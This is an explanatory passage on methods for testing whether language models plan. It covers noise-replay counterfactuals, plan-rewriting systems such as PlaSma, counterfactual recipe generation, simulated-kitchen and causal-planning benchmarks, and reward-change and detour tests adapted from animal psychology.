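The simplest way to account for chance is to run each prompt many times. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a version that needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

To test a goal change, one might run the tea and coffee prompts 20 times each, then score how similar the tea forecasts are to one another and to the coffee forecasts. If the goal has no effect, the two sets of scores should be about the same. To check whether any difference is larger than chance would explain, one pools the 40 forecasts, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and measures the difference again. After a thousand such splits, the p-value is very nearly the share that give a difference at least as large as the original.

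The result depends on the similarity score. Rauba and colleagues use one that compares numerical summaries of meaning, and they note that the test can detect only differences that the score measures. Such a score may well miss a change in the order of the steps, which was the only difference in the locked cupboard example.

### Replaying the random draws

Running the model repeatedly under each goal produces two sets of forecasts to compare. A strict counterfactual is how a single forecast would have changed under a different goal with the same random draws. Computing it requires a sampler that separates the random draws from the model's probabilities.

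Gumbel-Max sampling does this. For each option $i$ with probability $p_i$, the computer draws a random number $u_i$ from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the probability. It then takes the option with the largest total:

$$a = \arg\max_i \left(\log p_i + u_i\right), \qquad u_i = -\log(-\log r_i),$$

where each $r_i$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Over many draws, option $i$ wins with probability exactly $p_i$, so the outputs are statistically the same as those of any other correct sampler. But all the luck is now in the numbers $u_i$, which one can store and use again with an edited prompt.

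Suppose a person has put a mug on the counter, and a model gives the probabilities below for three possible next actions. The noise column is one random draw, and the totals for both goals use that draw.

| Next action | Probability, tea | Probability, coffee | Noise | Total, tea | Total, coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Take a tea bag | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.10 | **0.18** | −1.20 |
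| Take the coffee jar | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | −1.70 | **−0.32** |

With the same noise, the tea bag has the largest total when the goal is tea, and the coffee jar does when the goal is coffee. Only the goal differed between the two runs, so it caused the switch. With another noise draw, say 1.20, 0.30 and 0.90, filling the kettle has the largest total under both goals, so changing the goal doesn't affect this step.

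Two independent runs with the tea goal pick different actions 58 per cent of the time. If the second run has the coffee goal instead, the actions differ 67 per cent of the time, so most of the differences between tea and coffee runs are due to chance. With replayed noise, the action never changes if the goal stays the same. Changing the goal from tea to coffee changes the action in about 42 per cent of cases, and all of those changes are due to the edit.

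For a single action, you can see the drop from 0.4 to 0.1 directly in the model's probabilities. Replay is more useful for a forecast of 20 actions, which has too many possible sequences to list.

Replay also limits which changes can occur. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), Oberst and Sontag prove that an option $j$ can replace the original choice $i$ only if the edit multiplies $j$'s probability by a larger factor than $i$'s, a property they call counterfactual stability. In the example, changing the goal to coffee multiplies the kettle's probability by 1, the tea bag's by 0.25 and the coffee jar's by 4. A run that first picked the kettle may therefore switch to the coffee jar but never to the tea bag, although a fresh run with the coffee goal would pick the tea bag one time in ten.

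### From actions to whole texts

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). Their program stores the state of the random number generator at every token, because a rerun that started partway through a text from the original seed would apply the draws to the wrong tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues developed the same idea independently. They also showed how to work backwards from a finished text to noise that could have produced it, so the method doesn't require a recording of the original run.

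Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses its treasure. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With new random draws, the story diverged from the original within a few words. When they reused the original draws, the next sentence stayed the same, but the captain then wished for her lost love to return, and he did. In a larger test with 2,000 questions and two models, they replaced one word in each answer and regenerated the text after it. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the draws than when they made new ones.

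The researchers also had Llama 3 8B invent 114 people for a census. When they switched a person's sex and reused the same random noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing medians would not have shown this, because the men and women had the same median income.

Changing the captain's name altered the story's ending, even though a name should have no bearing on whether the story ends happily. Replaying the same noise removes differences due to random sampling, but the model's probabilities still respond to small changes in wording. Using replay to test a changed goal therefore requires the same control as before, which is to replay the noise with the original goal reworded and measure how much the forecast changes.

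Replay is also limited in practice because the noise is tied to positions in the text. If the new forecast has one extra word near the start, every later draw applies to a different word than before, and replay is probably little better than a fresh run from then on. Replay should work best when each draw decides a whole action, as in the mug example.

### What the replay holds fixed

The figure of 42 per cent depends partly on the sampler. Suppose a computer instead draws one number between 0 and 1 and finds the action on a ruler: the kettle from 0 to 0.5, the tea bag from 0.5 to 0.9, and the coffee jar from 0.9 to 1. Changing the goal to coffee moves the second boundary from 0.9 to 0.6. Replaying the same number under the new goal changes the action in only 30 per cent of cases, and a run that picked the kettle always picks it again. Both samplers give the right probabilities for each goal,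 so ordinary output cannot reveal which one gives the true counterfactual, however much of it one collects. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the Gumbel version because it is simple and has long been used in research on human choice.

Whether changing the goal has any effect does not depend on the sampler. Under either method, replay gives the same actions if the new goal doesn't change the probabilities, but some draws must lead to a different action if it does.

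Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that replay has a built-in bias towards outputs close to the original. In his view, the first output carries no information about what the model might have produced from a different prompt, so running the model again on the edited prompt already gives a valid counterfactual. This method needs no access to the sampler and works on any model. He adds that the bias is unhelpful for explanation, where researchers look for small edits with large effects.

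McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use this bias to rewrite a student's essay so that it would earn a different score but still resemble the student's own work. Their program recovers the noise behind the original essay, multiplies it by an adjustable factor, and replays it with the new target score in the prompt. A larger factor keeps the result closer to the original. That suits a teaching tool, but it also shows that the amount of text that survives a replay depends on the method as well as the edit.

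Repeated runs and replay should give the same answer to the narrower question of whether a goal affects the forecast, so the choice between them depends mainly on access and computing resources. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that sharing random draws between models led to the same conclusions with up to 75 per cent fewer samples.

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection, that the same word can mean different things before and after an edit. For example, a model playing a text adventure with numbered options might meet a bear in the woods and pick option 2, which is to hide. Suppose the researcher then replaces the scene with a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Replaying the noise favours "2" again because "2" was picked the first time,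 and so turns a cautious choice into a reckless one.

Their remedy is to carry over the meaning of the choice instead of its wording. A researcher first defines a variable $y$ for the meaning, such as cautious or courageous. The method then has three steps:

1. From the observed choice, work out the luck that lies behind its meaning.
2. Use that luck to find the likely meaning $y'$ of the choice in the new situation $s'$.
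3. Pick an action that fits this meaning, with probability

$$P(a \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid s', a)\,P(a \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}.$$

The last step starts from the model's ordinary probabilities in the new scene and keeps only the actions whose meaning matches $y'$. Suppose the model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the jungle, and only option 2 is courageous. If $y'$ is "cautious", option 2 is removed and the other two are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. The method requires only samples from the model, but many of them.

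Pona and colleagues tested their method on 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL, after altering the network so that it wrote about women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 40 per cent of cases with ordinary replay and in 4 per cent with their method. In a second test, they changed the last word of a prompt and tracked the emotion of the text that followed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the most likely emotion changed in 37 per cent of cases with ordinary replay and 5 per cent with their method. When another language model devised the categories, the gap was narrower, with changes in 67 per cent of cases with ordinary replay and 41 per cent with their method.

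These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the method is designed to preserve what the score measures. They do show how much meaning ordinary replay can lose. For a goal change, the hard part is choosing what to preserve. The researcher could preserve whether the person in the kitchen tidies up as they go, a habit that should stay the same when the goal changes from tea to coffee. Preserving the choice of drink would suppress the effect the method was supposed to measure.

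### A changed request to a control agent

Holding chance fixed shows that an edit changed the output, but not that the new output is right. Checking that requires knowing what would have happened. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies a case where this is possible because the environment is a computer simulation.

An operator asks a language model, Llama 3 8B, to set up a mobile phone base station. A typical request specifies a ten-second run with eight users, a rule for sharing capacity and 5 megabits per second for each user. The model turns the request into a settings file, the network runs, and the model reports the speeds and delays. The operator then wonders what the model would have reported after a different request. GPT-4 wrote 300 pairs of requests for the study. The requests in each pair differed only in the sharing rule, the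 number of users, the traffic or the duration.

The researchers reran the model on the edited request, reusing the random noise from its first run. The network also has random effects that nobody records, such as fading signals, so a separate neural network estimated them from the first run. A simplified simulator then used the estimate to produce the new speeds and delays. To find the right answer, the researchers reran the detailed simulation that stood in for the real network, using the edited request and the original random seed.

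Over 100 test cases, the average error in speed was 0.15 with replay and 0.28 when the researchers reran the whole detailed system with new random draws. For delay, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. GPT-4 compared the written reports with the correct one and picked the replayed report as the closest in 92 per cent of cases and the rerun report in 8 per cent. Errors grew when the researchers made the simplified simulator cruder.

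The comparison favours replay by design, because the correct answer and replay both keep the random draws from the first run, while the plain rerun makes new ones and scores lower as a result. The result shows that replay recovers the outcome under the original draws, even when it has to guess some of them.

These edits have almost no bearing on planning, because they changed instructions more than goals and none of them required the model to work out a sequence of steps. For example, if an operator changes "eight users" to "five users", the model has to copy a different number into the right field of the settings file.

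### Simulated walkers with a different desire

Another test against a simulator comes closer to changing what a person wants. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated people walking around a map with 24 places, four for each of six activities such as eating, studying and exercising. Each person has fixed preferences and beliefs about which places are open. The simulator picks an activity according to the preferences, then a place for it that the person believes is open, and then a route close to the shortest one.

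The model that predicts these walkers' destinations learned from the coordinates of 2,040 simulated walks. It contains three small transformers, the type of network that language models also use, but it is not a language model and has never processed any text. It uses a walker's earlier trips to estimate what they want and which places they think are closed. It then combines these estimates with the walk so far to give each of the 24 destinations a probability. Because the estimates are separate inputs to the last stage, a researcher can overwrite one without changing the other inputs.

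Replacing the walker's desire with an equal desire for each of the four places used for another activity raised the probability of those places by about 34 percentage points on average. Changing the walker's beliefs had a much smaller effect. Marking the intended destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for walkers not in the training data.

To check whether the changed predictions were right, Doering and colleagues stopped each walk halfway and edited the inferred desire or belief. They then made the same edit to the simulated walker and let the simulator choose a destination again. The simulator's destination was among the model's five most likely destinations in 33 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the type of edit and the training data. It was the model's most likely destination in 6 to 22 per cent.

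Five places picked at random would include the right one 21 per cent of the time, so the edits did carry information. But the agreement is modest. When the simulator generated a whole new walk to the new destination and the model saw the first half, its top five included the right place 46 to 59 per cent of the time. The researchers claim only "consistency" between model and simulator, not that the model can predict behaviour under a changed desire in general.

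A much simpler program should have done better than the trained model on the changed desires. The simulator chooses an activity and then one of its four places, so a rule that listed the places for the new activity would nearly always have the right one among its top five. This rule is the simplest form of recall by goal, yet on this test it would count as excellent prediction. The trained model probably did worse because it also used the first half of the walk, which led towards the old destination.

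A researcher could make the same comparison with a language model by describing the walk in words, changing the goal, replaying the noise, and comparing the model's answer with the simulator's. Doering and colleagues set language models aside because a prompt gives no access to an inferred desire that one could overwrite, but anyone can edit a goal stated in the prompt.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model plans. Suppose a program stores one script per goal, with a few random variations. When researchers replay its random numbers with a new goal, it switches to the other script, and only the goal can have caused the switch. If the people in the simulator follow the same scripts, the program's predictions match their behavior too. Replay can establish that the goal caused the change, and a simulator can measure how well the change matches a reference, but a program that never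 plans can pass both tests. To distinguish it from a planner, researchers would need to simulate situations in which the usual script fails, such as a kitchen without a kettle, and score the steps as well as the destination.

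## Rewriting everyday plans for a new condition

A familiar script stops working when something it depends on is missing. To book a doctor's appointment, most people look up the clinic's number, call, agree on a time and write it down. Someone without a phone has the same goal but cannot call. Other conditions narrow the goal, such as wanting to see a film at home. Researchers add similar constraints to formal planning problems, where a program can check the answer, but people usually have to judge whether a revised everyday plan would work.

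Brahman and colleagues built PlaSma to get small language models to write such plans about as well as GPT-3. They trained the models on three tasks:

- **Goal-based planning.** The model receives a goal and writes the steps.
- **Constrained planning.** It receives a goal and a condition and writes the steps.
- **Counterfactual replanning.** It receives a goal, an existing plan and a condition, and rewrites the plan.

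In the third task, the prompt already contains the usual script, so the model doesn't have to recall it, only adapt it.

### GPT-3 as the teacher

Nearly all the training material came from GPT-3. The researchers wrote five goals by hand, had GPT-3 extend the list, threw out the poor ones and repeated this until they had 100. Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, then used these as examples to write many more goals and a plan for each, about 140,000 pairs in all.

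The stronger Davinci version then generated the conditions from a prompt containing a plan and a request for a hindrance or specification that might affect it. The sample answer for a plan to use social media was a cracked phone screen. The resulting conditions concern places (no gardening shop nearby), equipment (no clay), safety (plates too heavy to lift) and the person (unable to read sheet music).

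Davinci also rewrote the plans. One worked example in its prompt was about learning to swim after forgetting one's swimsuit. The sample answer kept all seven original steps and inserted a step to ask the instructor where to borrow or buy a swimsuit. An example like this encourages the model to keep the old plan and change only the part directly affected by the condition.

To remove bad material, the researchers trained three "critics", small classifiers, on human judgements of plans, conditions and rewrites. A plan had to be on topic, complete and in a sensible order, and a rewrite also had to meet the condition. A condition had to make the goal more specific or harder to reach, though not impossible. The researchers kept an item only if the critic's confidence in it exceeded 0.65 for plans, 0.76 for conditions and 0.82 for rewrites. They then fine-tuned versions of the language model T5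 on the remaining 57,794 plans for ordinary goals and 43,690 sets of goal, plan, condition and rewrite.

### A verifier for the next step

A model trained this way can still write a step that sounds right but comes too early. In one example, it tends to put "write a check" third because "check" often occurs near "sales price". PlaSma+, the fuller version of the system, therefore adds a verifier that scores a proposed next step from 0 to 1, given the goal and the steps so far.

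The verifier learned from 3,000 plans written by people. The real next step served as a valid example, and the researchers made invalid ones by reordering, repeating or skipping steps. On new examples it reached an F1 score of 78 per cent. (F1 falls both when a system accepts wrong items and when it misses right ones.)

PlaSma+ keeps five partial plans at a time. It generates ten possible next steps for each, scores the extended plans and keeps the best five. The score is

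$$v(s_{\le t}) = \alpha \log p_\theta(s_{\le t}) + (1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{verifier}}(s_t \mid g, s_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the small model's probability for the plan up to step $s_t$, adjusted for length, and $g$ is the goal. Suppose the model gives 0.4 to a plan that continues with "write a check" and 0.2 to one that continues with "agree on a price", while the verifier gives these steps 0.1 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the scores are −1.26 and −1.23, so agreeing on a price narrowly wins.

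This search does not keep track of the situation, although comparing several continuations looks a little like planning. The verifier learned the usual order of steps from ordinary plans, so it mostly adds better knowledge of scripts. It could even count against a correct plan if the condition forced an unusual order. The researchers did give the verifier less weight in the two tasks with conditions, setting $\alpha$ to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

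### What the raters accepted

For each model, three crowd workers rated 300 outputs. They judged whether each plan had all the steps the condition required, dealt with the condition trivially, or failed. "Find money" would be a trivial answer to having no money. In counterfactual replanning, a majority of raters gave the top rating to 86.33 per cent of plans by PlaSma+ with 11 billion parameters and 90 per cent of those by Davinci, which has 175 billion. The difference was not statistically significant. In constrained planning, the best 11-billion-parameter model reached 93.33 per cent.

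The raters also marked kinds of error. The table gives the percentage of rewritten plans with each.

| Model | Missing steps | Steps that need editing | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaSma+, 3 billion | 19.33 | 13.33 | 6.00 |
| PlaSma+, 11 billion | 10.00 | 4.66 | 3.33 |
| Curie, with examples | 48.00 | 30.00 | 13.33 |
| Davinci, with examples | 8.66 | 4.33 | 2.66 |

Some of the rejected plans include an object or action associated with the condition that does nothing about the problem. In one, a person whose payment details are compromised enters them anyway and then verifies them. In another, someone who has difficulty bending down fetches a chair and uses it to open the fridge. In the constrained task, a person with limited mobility gets a cane, puts it in a backpack and walks to the bus stop. A model could write that plan if it had learned which things are associated with a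 cane but not what a cane is for.

The raters were also lenient. They accepted a plan for brushing one's teeth without toothpaste in which the person buys toothpaste, drives to the store and buys toothpaste again. Anyone who traced the effects of the first purchase would have seen that the trip and the second purchase were unnecessary.

### The other hand

The raters also accepted a rewritten plan for emptying a clothes dryer's lint filter when the lint trap is too hot to touch. In the original plan, the person grips the trap with their fingers, pulls it out, and lifts off the lint with the other hand. The rewritten plan changes only the first step, in which the person now grips the trap with a heat-resistant glove. The unchanged steps are worth looking at because the other hand, apparently bare, still lifts lint off the hot trap.

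The glove is easy to explain without an action model. The condition includes the words "too hot to touch", the old step has fingers touching the trap, and people often write about gloves and hot objects together. The lint step is more informative because neither the lint nor the second hand appears in the condition. A model must infer that the trap is still hot after it leaves the dryer to recognize that this step has to change too. A rewritten plan that put gloves on both hands or let the trap cool first would have been better evidence of an action model, though waiting for hot things to cool is common advice. A generous rater may have assumed that the plan meant a pair of gloves.

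A change to the plan that isn't mentioned in the condition is weaker evidence of planning if it belongs to another familiar script. When the game shop is too far away, PlaSma has the person order online and wait for delivery. Delivery isn't in the condition, but waiting for it is part of any script for online shopping. Many of the conditions are probably like this, because Davinci generated them as things that could plausibly get in the way.

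A valid rewrite shows that the model can fit a plan to a common obstacle, but recalling a known plan and adapting it would explain that too. Verbatim recall from the fine-tuning data looks unlikely. Brahman and colleagues compared the test plans with 10,000 training examples after removing the object from each goal and its steps, so that carrying a plate would count as a match for carrying a cup. They found no matching plans, and only 1.8 per cent of individual steps matched exactly. But they did not check the much larger body of text on which T5 and GPT-3 were first trained, and a model could also assemble a new plan from familiar pieces.

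The small models learned to rewrite from Davinci's answers, so their scores largely measure how well they imitate it. They learned from the finished text, whether Davinci had planned each rewrite or patched a script. Scores were lower on a test of 28 goals with conditions that other researchers had written to be unlike the training material. Raters judged 71 per cent of PlaSma's plans good, against 64 per cent for GPT-3 without examples, a difference of two plans. PlaSma's fall from 93 per cent is consistent with familiar conditions being easier, but the two sets of goals may also differ in other ways.

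### Changing one ingredient

In *Counterfactual Recipe Generation*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) scored how a model handles steps that the request doesn't mention. They gave the model a Chinese recipe and the name of a dish with one main ingredient changed. When red-braised pork becomes red-braised crucian carp, the steps have to change along with the ingredient. Cooks blanch the pork but not the carp, and they make diagonal cuts in the fish to help it marinate.

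The researchers call the actions that differ between two dishes pivot actions. They identified them by measuring how often each action occurs in recipes for the old dish ($f_b$) and the new one ($f_t$), using 1.55 million recipes from a Chinese website. They marked an action for removal if $f_b > 5f_t$ and $f_t < 0.01$, and for insertion if $f_t > 5f_b$ and $f_t > 0.1$. People with cooking experience decided the less clear cases. Turning one dish into the other took about 22 changes on average, with 13.6 removals and 8.8 insertions. An inserted action earned credit only if it was in a suitable place in the sequence.

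The test used 50 recipes for each of 50 pairs of dishes. All four methods used a GPT-2 model with 102 million parameters, fine-tuned on recipes for other dishes. The first two score columns show the percentage of outputs that contain each ingredient, and the last two show F1 scores out of 100.

| Method | New ingredient present | Old ingredient still present | Actions to remove | Actions to insert |
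|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, given only the new dish's name | 74.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-2, also given the old recipe | 71.8 | 15.2 | 26.9 | 15.3 |
| EduCat, edits the old recipe word by word | 43.5 | 51.3 | 23.2 | 4.4 |
| Delorean, writes the new dish and pulls it towards the old recipe | 90.8 | 0.3 | 27.3 | 15.4 |

Delorean nearly always got the ingredient right but made only about a third of the required changes to the actions. Scoring only the ingredient would have made it look far more competent. EduCat, which stays closest to the old text, did worst. When asked to turn steamed turbot into steamed hairy crab, it kept the turbot and the step of cutting its sides, which makes no sense for a hard shell.

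GPT-2 did about as well without seeing the old recipe as with it. Writing from the name of the dish resembles recall by goal, and for this model it worked better than adapting the old recipe with EduCat. Human cooks with over ten years' experience did adapt the old recipe, keeping far more of its wording than any of the models did, and raters judged their versions correct much more often. CHEF worked similarly, keeping a recipe and repairing the parts that would fail.

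GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the low scores are weak evidence about models in 2026. The measure is less dated, but because pivot actions are those that occur often in existing recipes, a model can get them right by having read about the new dish. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by leaving the tested dishes out of the fine-tuning data and checking that GPT-2's original training text didn't contain their recipes either. It would be hard to exclude those recipes for a model trained on much of the web.

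### Unmentioned steps in a simulated kitchen

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, tested newer models by running their cooking plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. The 100 tasks are ordinary dishes with no added condition, but many need steps that the task description leaves out. In one example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action is possible, but the salad is contaminated, and the simulator tracks the contamination from the chicken to the board to the vegetables.

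Hidden failures of this kind occurred in 56 of GPT-5.4's 100 plans, 32 of Gemini 3 Flash's and 29 of Claude Opus 4.6's. No model had more than 17 plans free of all errors. This is a strict measure, because the simulator also rejects plans for slips such as picking something up with full hands, and written recipes don't include steps like putting down a spoon.

Recipes seldom include washing the board either, so a model that reproduces typical recipes would leave that step out. The same models did better when given a second prompt to check their drafts against a list that included food safety and tracking the state of objects. Plans with hidden failures fell to 14 for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only to 29 for Gemini 3 Flash. A different prompt, which made the model reason about the state of the kitchen before each action, cut hidden failures by up to 72 per cent. At least two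 of the models could evidently work out the effects of actions better than their first drafts showed. However, the checklist listed what to look for, which makes the task easier than finding the problem unprompted.

### Asking for the causal link

A more direct approach is to ask why one step makes another possible. A script can record that people open a jar before washing it, but an action model also contains the reason they do so, that a sponge and water can reach the inside once the lid is off. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask for this reason in one of the 12 tasks of their Causal Plan benchmark. In another task, they ask what the direct result would be if a key condition for a step did not hold.

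The 1,200 questions come from video, most of it filmed from the point of view of the person acting. GPT-5.6-sol annotated each step with its requirements and effects, and wrote a "what if" question and expected answer for it. Other models filtered the questions, and two experts reviewed each one that remained. For the two tasks discussed here, GPT-5.6-sol also scored the tested models' written answers from 0 to 100 against a reference answer.

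| Model | What if a condition fails? | How does one step enable the next? | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 46.3 | 40.2 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.3 | 35.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 33.4 | 26.0 | 33.2 |
| Causal Planner, 8 billion | 46.5 | 40.0 | 45.3 |

Experts from the project scored 87.0 over all 12 tasks. They had helped to develop the tasks, so the general public might score lower.

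Lu, Gao and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that leading models imitate plausible sequences instead of tracking causes. But the benchmark doesn't test this alone, because a model must also understand the video. Without the video, GPT-5.6-sol's overall score dropped from 37.0 to 20.1. A model could know what a lid does and still lose marks because it failed to see that someone had removed it. Describing the same scenes in words would separate failures to understand the video from failures to track causes.

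Causal Planner complicates the argument in the paper's title. It is Qwen3-VL trained further on a million examples from the same process that produced the benchmark. Most of that training was ordinary next-token prediction, with reinforcement learning afterward. The model gained 12 points on Causal Plan but only 3.5 to 4.9 points on three outside benchmarks, so some of the larger gain probably reflects practice with this style of question.

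### Conditions that should change nothing

PlaSma's critics removed conditions that made no difference, so a model could learn to change the plan whenever it received a condition. *CoRE* (Vallurupalli and Ferraro, 2025) tested whether models can tell which conditions matter. In one of its stories, Sam can't sleep for fear of monsters until his father gives him a supposedly magic blanket. Sam's trust in his father is "outcome-variant", because without that trust the blanket probably wouldn't help. His being a small child is relevant but "outcome-invariant", because he would sleep well even if he were older. His being a boy is irrelevant.

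The researchers asked six models to write pairs of opposite conditions, such as trusting and not trusting the father. Half the pairs were supposed to be outcome-invariant, but when the researchers checked 100 pairs from each model, 94 of GPT-4o's and all 100 of Llama 3.1 70B's were outcome-variant. The models wrote conditions that changed the outcome even when the prompt asked for ones that didn't.

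The models were much worse at judging conditions than at writing them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.52 for recognising outcome-variant pairs and 0.59 for outcome-invariant ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.57 and 0.37. Vallurupalli and Ferraro say that most of the models are good at recognising whether a condition is relevant, but Llama scored 0.87 on relevant conditions and 0.00 on irrelevant ones, so it seems to have labelled nearly every condition relevant.

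These models date from 2024, and the test is about story outcomes, so it doesn't show how current models rewrite plans. It does suggest including conditions that should leave the plan unchanged, a control that PlaSma lacked. For example, having no phone prevents someone from booking a doctor's appointment the usual way, but it hardly matters if they are already at the clinic's front desk. A model that sends that person home to book online has responded to the words "no phone" without accounting for whether the plan still needs one.

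## Moving the reward or changing the route

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects the lever to deliver it, or only because it has pressed the lever so often before. Psychologists can test this by spoiling the food and seeing whether the rat stops pressing. They can also change the route to the food in a maze. Researchers have since adapted both tests for language models. Moving or spoiling the reward is close to changing the goal, and changing the route is a rule change.

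### Spoiled food

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes three stages of the test with spoiled food, known as outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make it want the pellets less, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so it can't learn anything new about the results of pressing.

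After moderate training, rats press the lever less for the spoiled food than for food they still want. To do this, a rat has to know that the lever produces this food and take into account that it no longer wants that food. After long training, rats often keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

Long training does not always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just drunk some. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through extra practice. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Then the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students with 99 practice trials showed no stronger habit than students with six, and the other four attempts also failed.

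Continued pressing is also ambiguous because it can come from a strong habit or from a weak grasp of what each action produces. The usual versions of the test do not separate the two.

### Where each door leads

A system that has stored where each choice usually leads can respond correctly to a change in reward without working through any steps. So a rat that stops pressing the lever may not have reasoned from the lever to the spoiled food, even though it seems to have. Psychologists therefore change the route as well. In a detour test, they block the usual path after the animal has learned it and see whether it takes the next shortest one.

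Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated a system with such a store, the successor representation. For each state $s$, it holds the number of visits the system expects to make to every state $s'$ from then on:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

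Here $\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')$ is 1 if the system is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to visits in the distant future. To judge a state, the system multiplies the expected visits by the current rewards $R$ and adds up the results:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with six rooms. A lobby has doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, where a chest holds $50. Each route ends after three rooms, so $\gamma$ can be 1. The system's expected visit counts are one each for rooms 1, 3 and 5 when it starts in room 1, and one each for rooms 2, 4 and 6 when it starts in room 2.

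In the reward change, the visitor finds $100 in room 5, and room 6 still has $50. In the route change, the chests stay as they were, but the doors lead to different rooms. The visitor is dropped in room 3 and finds that its door now leads to room 6, then is dropped in room 4 and finds that its door now leads to room 5.

| Situation | Stored value of room 1 | Stored value of room 2 | Choice | Best choice |
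|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rooms | $10 | $50 | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Room 5 now has $100 | $100 | $50 | Room 1 | Room 1 |
| Doors of rooms 3 and 4 rewired | $10 | $50 | Room 2 | Room 1 |

After the doors change, the system corrects its expectations for rooms 3 and 4, where it has seen the new connections. But its entry for room 1 still includes a visit to room 5 until the system starts from room 1 again, so it chooses room 2, which now leads to $10. A planner would combine the step from room 1 to room 3 with the new step from room 3 to room 6 and choose room 1.

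Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. The basic successor representation found the shortest path to a new reward at once, but no setting of its parameters let it pass the detour test. They describe other versions that can handle detours, either by replaying old experiences or by recomputing the expectations from single steps just before a choice, which requires an action model.

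The successor representation works much like recall by goal. The two doors resemble two scripts with known endings, and the system picks whichever ending is now worth more. Rats and language models can therefore succeed after a reward change without planning, so success after a route change is better evidence of planning.

Stored expectations can also fail after some reward changes, because they reflect the routes the system usually takes. Suppose room 2 had a second door that the system never used. A new prize behind that door would add nothing to the stored value of room 2.

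### CogEval in 2023

Momennejad and colleagues gave text versions of these tests to eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, Bard, Claude 1, LLaMA 13B, and models from Cohere and the Alpaca project. They used six maps. The simplest was the pair of corridors above, one was a tree, one was a longer version of the corridors with probabilistic connections, and three had clusters of closely connected places. The places were sometimes rooms connected by doors and sometimes people or objects connected by links.

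In some prompts, Momennejad and colleagues asked only for a route of a certain length. In others, they changed the rewards or the connections, added a shortcut, or blocked a path and offered a detour. They collected 30 answers per prompt from the three OpenAI models at each of three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), but only one per prompt and temperature from the other models. The number of answers for each combination of map, task, model and other settings therefore varied widely, and they report an average of 7.1.

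The table shows the average share of correct answers for four of the models.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a route of one step | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Find a route of two steps | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Find a route of three steps | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Rewards change, new path needed | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Rewards change, new policy needed | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
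| Connections change | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Shortcut appears | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Usual path blocked | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

(A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, so a new policy can involve different choices at several points.)

A system that relied on a successor representation would do much better when the rewards change than when the connections do. None of the four models did, and Claude 1 scored slightly higher on changed connections. The scores varied widely within each task and combine results from different maps, so small differences mean little. The models had trouble with both kinds of change, and the results give no sign that they had stored where each door led and failed to revise it.

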